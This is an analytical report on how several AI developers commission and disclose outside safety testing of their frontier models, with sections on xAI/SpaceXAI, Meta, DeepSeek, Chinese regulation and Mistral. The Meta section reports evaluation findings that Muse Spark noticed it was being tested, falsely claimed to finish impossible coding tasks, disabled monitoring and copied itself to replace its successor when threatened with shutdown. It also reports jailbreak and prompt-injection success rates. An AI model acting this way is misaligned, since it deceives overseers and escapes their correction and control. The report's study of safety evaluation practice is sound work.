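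Grok 4.5 was also a strange model to release without reported outside testing. SpaceXAI presented it as the first of a new family, and surprises seem most likely in new families. Yet SpaceXAI next reported outside testing for Grok 4.6, a follow-up that came five weeks later. If its policy had been to send only major new models to outsiders, it would have sent them Grok 4.5 and not Grok 4.6.

### Grok 4.6

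SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) announced Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and this time the model card has the same date. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has one sentence about outside testing for dangerous abilities. SpaceXAI gave third-party evaluators an unrestricted version of the model, and they "corroborated" the company's own hacking results.

SpaceXAI did not say whether it made the unrestricted version by only switching off the filters or by also removing the model's training to refuse. It also did not say when the evaluators had access. The card's list of changes for 17 August includes unspecified "clarity updates", so the sentence may have been written after the release.

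"Corroborated" could mean that the evaluators repeated SpaceXAI's tests and got similar numbers, or that they ran their own tests and agreed with its general conclusion. That conclusion was that Grok 4.6 had improved mostly at defending systems and less at attacking them from start to finish. Agreement from different tests would be stronger evidence, because repeating a flawed test can produce the same misleading result.

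SpaceXAI's own results moderately support its conclusion. On its private test of finding and fixing security problems in code, Grok 4.6 scored 58.7%, up from 49.4% for Grok 4.5. Its score on CVE-Bench, which tests a model's ability to attack copies of real web applications, rose less, from 35.2% to 39.8%.

On CyberGym, which also measures offensive ability, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 card lists 79.7% for Grok 4.6 and 79.0% for Grok 4.5. Both versions of the Grok 4.5 card had listed 80.4% for Grok 4.5, which would mean that the newer model did slightly worse. The company probably reran the older model under new conditions. The difference is small and doesn't change the overall comparison. It is unclear which of these figures the outside evaluators corroborated, if they looked at CyberGym at all.

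Anthropic published much more than this about UK AISI's hacking test of Claude Opus 4.7, without giving away dangerous details.

Based on the hacking evaluators alone, Grok 4.6 would be at step 1. But in a footnote, SpaceXAI credits Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, with running FORTRESS-RN, which tests whether the model refuses dangerous requests about radiological and nuclear weapons. Grok 4.6 responded correctly 97.9% of the time. If Scale AI ran it before the release, this one refusal test on one subject would move Grok 4.6 to step 3, the same step as Meta's Muse Spark, because it is a safety test by a named outsider with a published result.

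Scale AI may have tested Grok 4.5 as well. The Grok 4.6 card lists both models' scores as 97.9% and credits Scale AI with the results. The Grok 4.5 card lists the same score but cites Scale AI only as the creator of the test. So either Scale AI tested Grok 4.5 by mid-July and SpaceXAI did not mention it, or Scale AI tested it later and got the same score. In the first case, Grok 4.5's zero would partly reflect poor reporting.

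Neither card mentions outside testing of how much the models could help with biological weapons, an area xAI had once called its highest concern. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three times the expert score that xAI had quoted for Grok 4. SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 was below the company's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, but did not print those thresholds beside the scores.

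### Named partners, unnamed evaluators

At the end of the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI thanks 14 organisations by name. Twelve of them tested how useful the model is. Artificial Analysis tested it on office work, Mercor on coding, banking, consulting and law, and Databricks on questions about office documents. Four small engineering firms had it design circuits and mechanical parts. The other two organisations are Harvey, which created a legal benchmark that another partner, Vals AI, ran, and Scale AI.

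For each of the twelve, readers learn which firm ran which test and how Grok 4.6 scored, and usually which software the model worked in and how much reasoning effort it used. A sceptical reader can ask the firm about it. But only one verb describes the work of the evaluators who tested whether the model could break into computer systems.

At least three benchmark partners probably had the model before the public did. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) appeared on the day of the release with a full set of results, including some from long office projects that took Grok 4.6 about 53 steps per task. The firm is much more likely to have had early access than to have run all of this in a few hours. SpaceXAI's announcement that day also included scores from DeepSWE and FrontierCode, which the card credits to two other partners, Datacurve and Cognition.

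The evidence for the rest is weaker. Vals AI's *Grok 4.6* gives the release date but not the date when Vals AI began testing. SpaceXAI did not add the results from Normal Factory, one of the engineering firms, until 17 August, so that firm may have started testing after the release. The others could have had access before or after the release.

Early access for these firms weakens some of the excuses a developer might offer for not using outside safety testers. SpaceXAI was evidently able to share an unreleased model, agree on terms and collect results in time for a launch. It also gave access to a competitor. Cognition makes AI coding tools that compete with Cursor, and Cognition's own model appears in the same chart as Grok 4.6. Giving Cognition access shows that SpaceXAI's concern about leaks is not great enough to rule out access for a safety group.

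The evaluators' names may be missing for more innocent reasons. An unrestricted model is more sensitive than the ordinary one that a benchmark partner needs. Some evaluators, particularly government institutes, may also ask for anonymity. SpaceXAI had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, so CAISI could be one of the unnamed evaluators, but no public evidence shows that it was. But OpenAI and Meta both named the firm that tested their models' hacking ability, so it seems a developer can name an evaluator and still keep the details private.

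The simplest explanation for why SpaceXAI takes care to credit the benchmark firms but not the safety evaluators may be that benchmark results help sell the model. A high score from a named firm advertises both the firm and SpaceXAI, and coding customers will want to know who measured it. Few customers choose a model because an outside laboratory found it no better at hacking than the developer had claimed. If so, SpaceXAI need not be trying to hide the safety evaluators.

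### What xAI's frameworks promise

xAI left outside review optional in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It kept the right to redact what it publishes, and said that it may give unredacted versions to qualified outside red teams or government agencies. A company can follow such a policy and never send a model to anyone.

Under the same framework, xAI would deploy a model only if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, an honesty test. xAI ran and graded the test itself, and reported a dishonesty rate of 49% for the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1, up from 43% for Grok 4. An outside check would have been useful because a small change in grading could have pushed the result over the limit.

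In December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, xAI published a successor, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The law requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

The later cards show no consistent approach to outside testing under the new framework. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI mentioned the framework when describing its own tests for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and described the outsiders' work separately. The Grok 4.5 card doesn't mention the framework. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI used the framework for its biology and chemistry thresholds, but it reported no outside testing of the model's abilities in those areas. The outsiders worked on hacking. None of the cards presents outside testing as a requirement of the framework, and the company seems to have decided on it separately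 for each release.

### Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.8

SpaceXAI published *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) on 21 September and described the model's safeguards as its "best-calibrated" so far, but no model card for Grok 4.7 has been found. One may exist, since the cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 came out six and seven weeks after the models' release. By 10 November, however, Grok 4.7 had been public for just over seven weeks.

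Outside testing of Grok 4.6 is of little use for judging its successor, Grok 4.7, which has a new and larger base model. SpaceXAI also trained Grok 4.7 for longer on harder tasks, many of which take hours to complete. It scored 38.0% on a test of long jobs in a computer terminal, compared with 20.3% for Grok 4.6. Better performance on long technical tasks could also make a model better at hacking, so the evaluators would need to repeat their tests to know whether their conclusion holds for Grok 4.7.

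Grok 4.8 was unreleased on 10 November. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported that the model was then in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, and that Musk planned to offer it to some users of the company's Grok Bot later that week. Outsiders may already have had an earlier version, but they would have had only a few days to test the one those users were due to receive.

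## Why did Meta's reported outside testing grow between Llama 4 and Muse Spark?

Meta reported no outside safety testing of Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. A year later it named ten outside organisations that had worked on the safety of its next flagship, Muse Spark. Too much else changed at Meta in that year for a comparison of the two releases to show why the reported testing grew. Meta's description of the outside work is more informative because it separates the risks that outsiders tested from those they only advised on.

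| | Llama 4 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Release | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Weights | Open | Closed |
| Unit in charge | Meta's earlier AI teams | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Score on the Virology Capabilities Test | 26.1% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 49.7% |
| California's disclosure law | Not yet in force | In force |
| Outside organisations named | None | Ten |
| Step on the disclosure scale | 0 | 3 |

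Llama 4's zero shows only that the Future of Life Institute found nothing in public, because Meta had skipped the survey.

Meta was already working with outside safety experts at about the time Llama 4 came out. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes a set of computational biology tasks that Meta built with Faculty AI, a British AI company, and other specialists, and first used in early 2025. Building a test with outsiders isn't the same as letting them test a model, and there is no sign that Faculty AI tested Llama 4. Still, Meta was probably less closed to outsiders in 2025 than its zero for reported outside testing of Llama 4 suggests.

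### The organisations that tested Muse Spark

Fortune (2026) covered the launch of Muse Spark on 8 April, and Meta's safety report is dated 28 April. The report names ten organisations, five of which seem to have tested the model itself: Irregular, Handshake AI, Scale AI, Gray Swan and Apollo Research.

Irregular tested the model's hacking ability with 37 private challenges, giving it 20 attempts at each. Twenty-seven required a single complex task, and the model solved 19 of them. The other ten were complete attacks across several connected machines, and it solved none. According to Meta, the model sometimes broke into the first machine but consistently failed to move on to the next. Meta ran the same challenges with its own software and found no significant difference. These results are good evidence for Meta's conclusion that the hacking risk was moderate. They are also much easier to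 assess than SpaceXAI's statement that unnamed evaluators "corroborated" its results for Grok 4.6.

Handshake AI spent about 149 hours trying to jailbreak pre-release versions by hand. Its testers concentrated on self-harm and on violent, sexual and other crimes, so they mostly tested for everyday harms rather than catastrophic ones. Nine of their 58 attempts on the version meant for Meta's own assistant worked. Meta changed the system in response, and when the testers retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, only two still worked.

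Scale AI ran its own refusal test, FORTRESS, in which a lower score is better. Muse Spark scored 20.3 and the version in Meta's assistant scored 24.0, compared with 13.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Scale AI is not an independent evaluator of Meta's models. According to FlowVideo's *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*, a vendor's blog post, Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion in June 2025. Alexandr Wang, who co-founded and ran Scale AI, became Meta's Chief AI Officer that month. Meta lists the Chief AI Officer as one of two key decision-makers on Muse Spark's risk level, so a company Wang had recently run supplied some of the evidence for a decision he helped make. The unflattering scores suggest that Scale AI was not lenient, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. Muse Spark would still be at step 3 without Scale AI.

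Like AgentDojo, Gray Swan's test measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time against Muse Spark and 1.2% or less against the three rival models in Meta's comparison. Meta said the result mattered less for its assistant because the assistant could do little with outside tools.

### What Apollo Research found

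Apollo Research found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognising a test more often than any model it had examined before. In its written reasoning, the model often called a scenario an "alignment test" and named organisations such as Apollo Research. It also reasoned that it should behave well because someone was assessing its safety.

This makes Apollo Research's other results hard to interpret. In tests that gave the model a goal but no strong pressure to achieve it, Muse Spark concealed or misrepresented information in 8% of cases on average. The rate reached 30% on impossible coding tasks, which the model falsely claimed to have finished. Apollo Research warned that it was difficult to tell how much such results reflected real good behaviour and how much the model was adjusting its behaviour because it was being tested.

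The behaviour was worse under stronger pressure. When the model learned that its goal conflicted with its developers' plans and that they would shut it down, it tried to disable the monitoring at rates that Meta calls "significant". In a similar scenario, it often copied itself to another server and replaced the model that was due to succeed it. Meta gives no figures for either result. The scenarios were artificial and encouraged the behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

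Meta then checked whether awareness of being tested had distorted its results. It compared answers that expressed this awareness with answers that did not, and found a significant difference in three evaluations. Meta's headline figure is three out of 20, but its detailed comparison covers only ten evaluations, so three out of ten seems fairer. Meta cautions that this comparison can't establish causation.

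The same analysis is a good argument for using outside testers. Muse Spark's output showed suspicion that it was being tested in 17.6% of cases on public tests, but in only 1.0% on Meta's private tests. If Meta had relied on its private tests, it would have seen little sign of a problem. Apollo Research's scenarios revealed the problem, though Meta says it found almost no such awareness in the tests of dangerous abilities that informed the launch.

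Meta's decision to publish these findings also suggests that it wanted outside testing for more than publicity, since a company seeking only publicity would have had little reason to describe its model replacing its own successor. But Meta wrote the summary, so readers would need Apollo Research's full results to know whether it left out anything worse.

### The organisations that advised Meta

Outsiders had a different role in biology and chemistry, where the risk was highest. Under Meta's safety framework, a model is "high risk" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of several catastrophic scenarios, such as a small group with limited skills making a biological weapon. Meta couldn't rule this out for Muse Spark without safeguards, so it rated the model "high risk" and added safeguards before releasing it.

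The advisers were Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design and SecureBio. Faculty AI also worked with Meta to build 44 tasks based on the obstacles a real attacker would face. Experts wrote the marking schemes, and an AI model marked the answers. Muse Spark earned at least half of the points on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, 8 of the 16 biological tasks and 12 of the 13 tasks on planning and carrying out an attack. A separate group of consultants reviewed some of the tasks and answers for Meta and agreed that Muse Spark could lower barriers for attackers.

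That review gave Meta an outside opinion on its results, but not an independent measurement. Meta ran several of the other biology tests itself, using tests that SecureBio wrote or co-wrote. Meta also ran the main tests of its safeguards, including one in which its assistant refused 98.0% of SecureBio's dangerous biology prompts. Scale AI's refusal test may have covered some similar requests.

Keeping the 44 tasks in-house is defensible because the questions are sensitive, and Meta ran them on an isolated computer cluster with restricted access. But an outside firm independently measured Muse Spark's hacking ability, which Meta considered a moderate risk, while no outside organisation appears to have done the same for biology.

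Charlemagne Labs had a similar advisory role on fraud. It analysed how scams make money and wrote a test in which one AI model tries to persuade another to click a link or install software.

Meta also gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its users before the full release. It says it first did a preliminary risk assessment and switched on the biology and chemistry safeguards. It is unclear whether all the outside evaluators had reported before these users got access, so some of the "pre-deployment" testing may have come before the full release but after the early access began.

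### What the timing can separate

Four changes between Llama 4 and Muse Spark could have contributed to the growth in Meta's reported outside testing. The leadership of Meta's AI work changed in June 2025, when Wang arrived and Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs. California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026. Muse Spark itself came with closed weights and a "high" rating. Meta released no other flagship between the two models, so the order of these changes doesn't show which ones contributed.

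There are still some reasons to weigh these explanations differently. The new leadership arrived early enough to shape the whole project, and Fortune reported that Meta had rebuilt its AI systems from the ground up over nine months. New testing arrangements would have been a natural part of that rebuild. But leadership can't explain all of the growth, because Meta's work with Faculty AI on biology began before Wang arrived.

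The models' growing danger is another plausible reason. When Meta later ran the same tests on both models, Muse Spark scored nearly twice as high as Llama 4 Maverick on the Virology Capabilities Test. Llama 4 Maverick scored zero on three of five computational biology tasks, while Muse Spark scored between 4% and 60% on those three. But if biological risk had been Meta's main reason for using outside evaluators, it would probably have commissioned independent biology tests. The risk seems to better explain why Meta hired so many biosecurity advisers than why it sent Muse Spark to Apollo Research or Handshake AI.

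Llama 4 was not obviously harmless either, since its virology score was already slightly above that of human experts.

Closed weights and the "high" rating are hard to separate as explanations for the growth in reported outside testing. Meta's safeguards include refusals and long-term monitoring of users. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing and run it where the developer can't monitor them. Meta didn't test Muse Spark against malicious retraining because it assumed that users would have no access to the weights. An open release would therefore have needed a different safety case, and probably more outside testing.

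The case for testing is stronger when a model's weights are open, because the developer can't fix its mistakes after release. This counts against the idea that closing the weights led directly to more testing, but closing them could have had an indirect effect. Customers who buy access to a hosted model may ask for safety documents, while a company that gives its model away may expect the public to find the faults.

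The disclosure law can explain why Meta reported its outside testing, but not why it commissioned so much. The law doesn't require any testing, and SpaceXAI, which it also covered, reported none for Grok 4.5. The EU's code of practice didn't oblige Meta to do anything either, since Meta had refused to sign it. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Meta may have wanted to be ready for stricter rules.

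Around the launch, Meta announced an updated framework and a new series of safety reports, which would include "where our evaluations fell short". This suggests the company had changed its general approach to reporting, but it doesn't show whether the new approach would apply to every model.

### What Meta's later models add

Meta published another safety report in June, for a version of Muse Spark that reasons longer before answering. Meta repeated a subset of the earlier tests and kept the "high" rating for the model without safeguards, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*.

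Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July. Unlike the first report, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* also covers the model's general abilities, from coding to health. Meta offered this version to outside developers through an API, which made safety testing more important. Meta had postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new kinds of biological weapons, partly because there was no API. It had also said it wanted to make the system more resistant to jailbreaks before opening one. In Meta's hardest test, attacks on the assistant had succeeded 52% of the time.

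OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records an incident during Irregular's test of Muse Spark 1.1. It is unclear whether that test began before the model's release, but it shows that Meta kept working with at least one outside evaluator after the launch of the new lab's first model, which was when Meta had most to gain from good publicity.

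Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September 2026, and the role of outside evaluators in that release is unknown. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that Meta was also working on an AI agent that could act for its users around the clock. Such an agent would make several of the earlier findings more urgent. In one of Meta's own tests, the first Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases when it acted as a company's email agent and had no other way to protect its goal or avoid replacement. Meta had said this risk did not yet apply because its assistant didn't work that way.

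Later in September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's own staff could have raised those concerns, so the delay is not evidence of outside testing.

Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on 10 August, would be the most useful comparison. Like Llama 4, it has open weights, but it came after Meta's reorganisation and the new law. If outsiders tested Glimmer as thoroughly as they tested Muse Spark, whether a model's weights are open would be a poor explanation for the increase in testing, and a company-wide change would be a better one.

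It is unclear whether any outside evaluator tested Glimmer for safety before its release. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* lists safety, chemistry and biology among the subjects of its benchmark results, but outsiders may not have run those tests. Meta shared the model early with a benchmark partner, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), so it was able to give outsiders access before release.

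Even if Meta confirmed that Glimmer had no outside safety testing, the reason would be hard to determine, because Glimmer is also much less capable than Meta's flagship. Artificial Analysis gave it 35 points on its general index, compared with 57 for Muse Spark 1.2 and 14 for Llama 4 Maverick. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported that the 30-billion-parameter model is small enough to run on a personal computer. Meta could therefore have skipped outside testing because it thought the model was too weak to be dangerous, regardless of whether it planned to release the weights.

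Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, has almost the same general score as Glimmer, and in Meta's tests it scored 41.6% on the Virology Capabilities Test, nearly twice the human expert score. Glimmer may know less biology than Kimi K2.5, but its general score is not enough to rule out a similar level of risk.

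## What do DeepSeek, other Chinese developers and Mistral do instead?

Muse Glimmer competes with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and the French company Mistral. Of these five developers, only Z.ai is known to have reported that outsiders tested a flagship model before release, and it commissioned no such testing of its next flagship. The five developers' own published safety tests mostly measure whether a model gives offensive or illegal answers, so they provide little evidence of what the model could help an attacker do.

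The four Chinese companies also have to satisfy a state regulator before offering a chatbot to the public in China, so "no external testing" is too simple a description of them. However, the regulator is mainly interested in what the chatbot says.

| Developer | Its own published safety testing | Outside safety testing reported before release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1: harmful answers, bias and jailbreaks. V4: none found | None |
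| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max: no tests of dangerous abilities found | None |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2: automated red-teaming | None found |
| Z.ai | GLM-5: no tests of dangerous abilities found | GLM-4.6: a government-linked academy. GLM-5: none commissioned |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3: no tests of dangerous abilities found | None |

### DeepSeek's safety report on R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, includes a safety report with results from thousands of test questions. DeepSeek must have finished this report well after the release, because it includes benchmark scores that the company looked up in April and compares R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after R1.

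The study later appeared on the cover of the peer-reviewed journal *Nature*, China Daily reported. The journal's reviewers may have asked for the safety report. None of the nine companies in the 2026 index reported an outside review of their own tests, and peer review is fairly close to one. But reviewers usually judge a paper without running the model or seeing the full logs, and anyone had been able to download R1 for months by the time the study appeared in *Nature*.

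DeepSeek used six public benchmarks on subjects such as fraud, self-harm, bias and hate speech. For four of them, it copied the scores from HELM, a Stanford project that tests models after release. These scores are the only outside measurements in the safety report. DeepSeek ran the other two benchmarks itself. It also wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the answers.

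R1's results depend heavily on whether it has the filter DeepSeek uses on its own service. The filter checks each user message for keywords, then has another DeepSeek model, V3, review flagged conversations and decide whether to withdraw the answer.

| DeepSeek's test | R1 without the filter | R1 with the filter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's own questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
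| Unsafe answers when a jailbreak was added | 85.9% | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| Safety score across 50 languages (higher is better) | 74.2% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Safety score on HarmBench (higher is better) | 35.0% | 89.3% | 83.3% |

Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter. DeepSeek acknowledged the problem and advised other companies to build a similar filter, but someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to install one. DeepSeek linked the poor HarmBench score to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, which makes that score less worrying. The jailbreak result is harder to dismiss, and open weights alone don't explain it, because Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers only 29.7% of the time in the same test.

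DeepSeek's written conclusions also make R1 sound safer than its figures do. The company wrote that R1 does exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. In that category, 6.6% of R1's answers were unsafe with the filter, but 28.9% were unsafe without it, a higher rate than for any of the five other models compared. An independent evaluator would probably have pointed out this discrepancy.

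None of these tests measured how much R1 could help someone with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. DeepSeek's questions cover terrorism and cybercrime, but the grader only labeled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. An unsafe answer could be useless to an attacker, and a model that refuses could still be very useful to someone who retrains it.

### What DeepSeek published about V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 without a comparable safety report. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is more than 50 pages long but has no section on safety. DeepSeek tested V4's knowledge, reasoning, coding and handling of long documents. It also had people do a blind comparison of V4's work with Claude Opus 4.6's on 30 Chinese office tasks. It asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4 was good enough to be their main coding model, and 52% said yes. The limitations DeepSeek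 discusses are V4's complicated architecture and the company's own incomplete understanding of how to keep training stable.

DeepSeek (2026) also published an eight-page model card, dated three days after V4's release. It covers the model's architecture, licence, intended uses and training data, but lists no safety tests or outside evaluators. Its headings closely match those in the EU's documentation form for general-purpose models. DeepSeek probably wrote the card to meet EU documentation rules and added little beyond what the form requires.

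V4 seems capable enough to need safety testing. DeepSeek estimated that its reasoning was about three to six months behind the leading closed models, although CAISI later found that V4 did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had not reported.

DeepSeek may have run safety tests without publishing them. In an undated explanation of how its models work, it lists safety assessments and red-team testing among its precautions, but it gives no results and names no outside tester. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). They promised to red-team their models for severe threats and to be open about what their frontier models can and can't do.

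A company can keep the promise to red-team without involving outsiders or publishing anything. The promise of openness is easier to check, and DeepSeek seems to have kept only part of it for V4, since it described the model's useful abilities at length but didn't describe its dangerous ones. DeepSeek may still publish more, since it called this version of V4 a preview and its safety report on R1 also came late.

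### China's checks before launch

China has regulated generative AI services since August 2023 under the Interim Measures. These rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company that only does research or only serves customers abroad is exempt. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this category includes general-purpose chatbots.

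Registration usually works as follows:

1. The company assesses its own service against a technical standard, or hires a third party to do it.
2. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and puts its own questions to the model.
4. The national regulator makes the final decision. The authorities publish the names of registered services, but not their test results.

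A company that builds its service on someone else's registered model can use a simpler local procedure.

China's cybersecurity standards committee published the technical standard in February 2024, and a national standard with a similar approach replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, and spreading pornography. The other four cover discrimination, commercial violations such as theft of trade secrets, violations of people's rights, such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

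The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a list of harmless ones. The limit on refusing harmless questions is meant to stop a chatbot from passing by refusing to discuss politics at all.

These tests cover political content thoroughly but barely cover dangerous abilities. A question about making explosives could appear under terrorism or violence, but the model passes by refusing to answer. None of the 31 risks concerns whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, break into a network by itself or deceive its developers. The 2024 standard urges companies to watch for risks from deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons, but it includes no test or pass mark for them.

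DeepSeek's filter for R1 reflects similar priorities. One of the 11 rules in its instructions requires answers to comply with local policies and laws, and another forbids explaining how to get around network restrictions. A single rule on illegal activities covers weapons, drugs and hacking.

Huawei and Zhejiang University went further and built their own version of R1 to meet the government's standards. According to *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025), the model is meant to avoid toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal behaviour, which is quite different from what a Western biosecurity expert would mean by "safe".

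The Future of Life Institute's grades show a similar split. For current harms, which includes scores on ordinary safety benchmarks, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, better than Meta's D- and xAI's F. For risk assessment, which includes tests of dangerous abilities, both got an F, below Meta and xAI. Current harms also includes privacy, watermarking and military use, so the content rules can't fully explain the higher grades. But the Institute attributes much of the Chinese companies' rating to China's regulatory environment.

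The state check is also a poor guide to the safety of open-weight models because it applies to the service in China. R1 with its filter might pass a test that the downloadable version would fail badly. It is also unclear how often the regulator repeats its test as models are updated, though the 2024 standard asks a company to repeat its own assessment after an important update.

If the disclosure scale included state checks of this kind, a registered Chinese chatbot would be at step 2, because the public knows who tested it but not what they found. The zeros for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai therefore mean only that these companies reported no outside testing beyond whatever the state required. Outsiders may still have tested the models before launch.

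### Z.ai's two answers

Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) on GLM-4.6. CAICT is a research body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It is separate from the internet regulator that registers chatbots, so this work was probably more than the ordinary registration test.

Z.ai said that the deepest access it had given outsiders was to a helpful-only model, with no limit on the number of queries. No other developer in that edition reported unlimited queries. Z.ai also said that it kept no record of the testers' prompts or the model's answers, and that testers could publish without its approval after the release. Z.ai gave up little control by letting them publish, because GLM-4.6 has open weights and anyone can test it once it is released.

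It is less clear what CAICT tested for. Z.ai described it as "general safety issues", which could mean the same kind of content the registration test covers. But according to the Institute's entry, outside evaluations of situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence finished before Z.ai rolled the model out widely to its own staff. If CAICT did those evaluations, it went far beyond the content rules and tested for several risks that Western evaluators study. The entry cites no published results, so GLM-4.6 stays at step 2 and outsiders can't tell which description is more accurate.

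For GLM-5 in 2026, Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no external pre-deployment testing. That wording doesn't rule out tests that a state body carried out on its own authority. Z.ai may also have decided that a ministry's academy didn't meet the survey's definition of an independent organisation, although it had named CAICT the year before. But Z.ai had been willing to report the GLM-4.6 arrangement, so it most likely released GLM-5 without anything similar.

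Z.ai's reason is unknown. It had already given outsiders a helpful-only model once, so it knew how, and a general reluctance to let outsiders see its models is an unlikely explanation. The index's reviewers criticised Z.ai for deferring entirely to government guidance on the most extreme risks, which they called "complete passivity". If that is fair, its choice makes sense, because Chinese rules don't require anyone to test for dangerous abilities. The reviewers also considered Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers. Its answer of "none" for GLM-5 is a good example, since Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey at all.

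### Alibaba and Moonshot

According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba's Qwen team works on the safety of the model itself, and its security team adds another layer of protection. The Institute also praises Alibaba for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. But in the detailed entry for Qwen 3.5 Max, the Institute found no mention of tests for scheming or misalignment, or of any method for drawing out dangerous abilities. It is unclear which disclosure the Institute was praising.

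The Institute also found no public bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report faults, at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. Such a programme is a cheap way to learn from outsiders after release, though it doesn't replace testing beforehand. Even xAI has one, but it excludes the behaviour of xAI's models.

The index doesn't cover Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes red-teaming that it did itself with Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates attacks automatically. The company compared Kimi K2 with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba on harmful requests, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. The report mentions no outside safety evaluator. Moonshot published more about safety for Kimi K2 than DeepSeek did for V4, but its tests again measured how a model responds to harmful requests. They wouldn't have revealed the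 virology knowledge that Meta later measured in Kimi K2.5.

### Who could test Chinese models before release

Several organisations in China could do external testing before release. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a joint framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for risks in areas such as hacking, biology and deception. Later that year, Concordia AI launched a platform that tracks similar risks in models from many companies. Both projects tested models that had already been released. Shanghai AI Laboratory also develops its own models, so competitors might be wary of giving it unreleased ones.

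The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is another candidate. Its founding dean, Yi Zeng, was one of the seven experts who graded the companies for the 2026 index. CAICT is the only one of these four bodies that a Chinese developer in the index has named as a pre-release tester. So the expertise exists in China, but the companies seldom seem to use it early enough.

Western evaluators face more obstacles. The US put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025, so an American evaluator would need legal advice before sending the company any restricted technology. CAISI is an awkward partner for Z.ai because it is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the blacklist. The Institute notes that leading Chinese companies also face US allegations of military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny.

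For security reasons, a biology evaluator may be unwilling to send its most sensitive questions to a server in China, and a Chinese developer may be unwilling to put an unreleased model on a server abroad. After an open-weight release, the evaluator can run the model on its own computers, which removes both problems.

Some cooperation is possible despite these obstacles. DeepSeek had trouble using OpenAI's o1 from mainland China and took OpenAI's published figures for part of its comparison. But it also relied on Stanford's scores and used an American model to grade its safety tests. There is no public record of a Western evaluator asking a Chinese developer for early access, so whether Chinese developers would refuse is unknown.

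### Mistral

Mistral faces none of these political obstacles. It is based in Paris, so a British or American evaluator could work with it about as easily as with Google DeepMind. Yet the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of outside testing for Mistral Large 3, or of Mistral itself testing the model for dangerous abilities. The institute gave Mistral the lowest overall score of the nine companies, just below DeepSeek.

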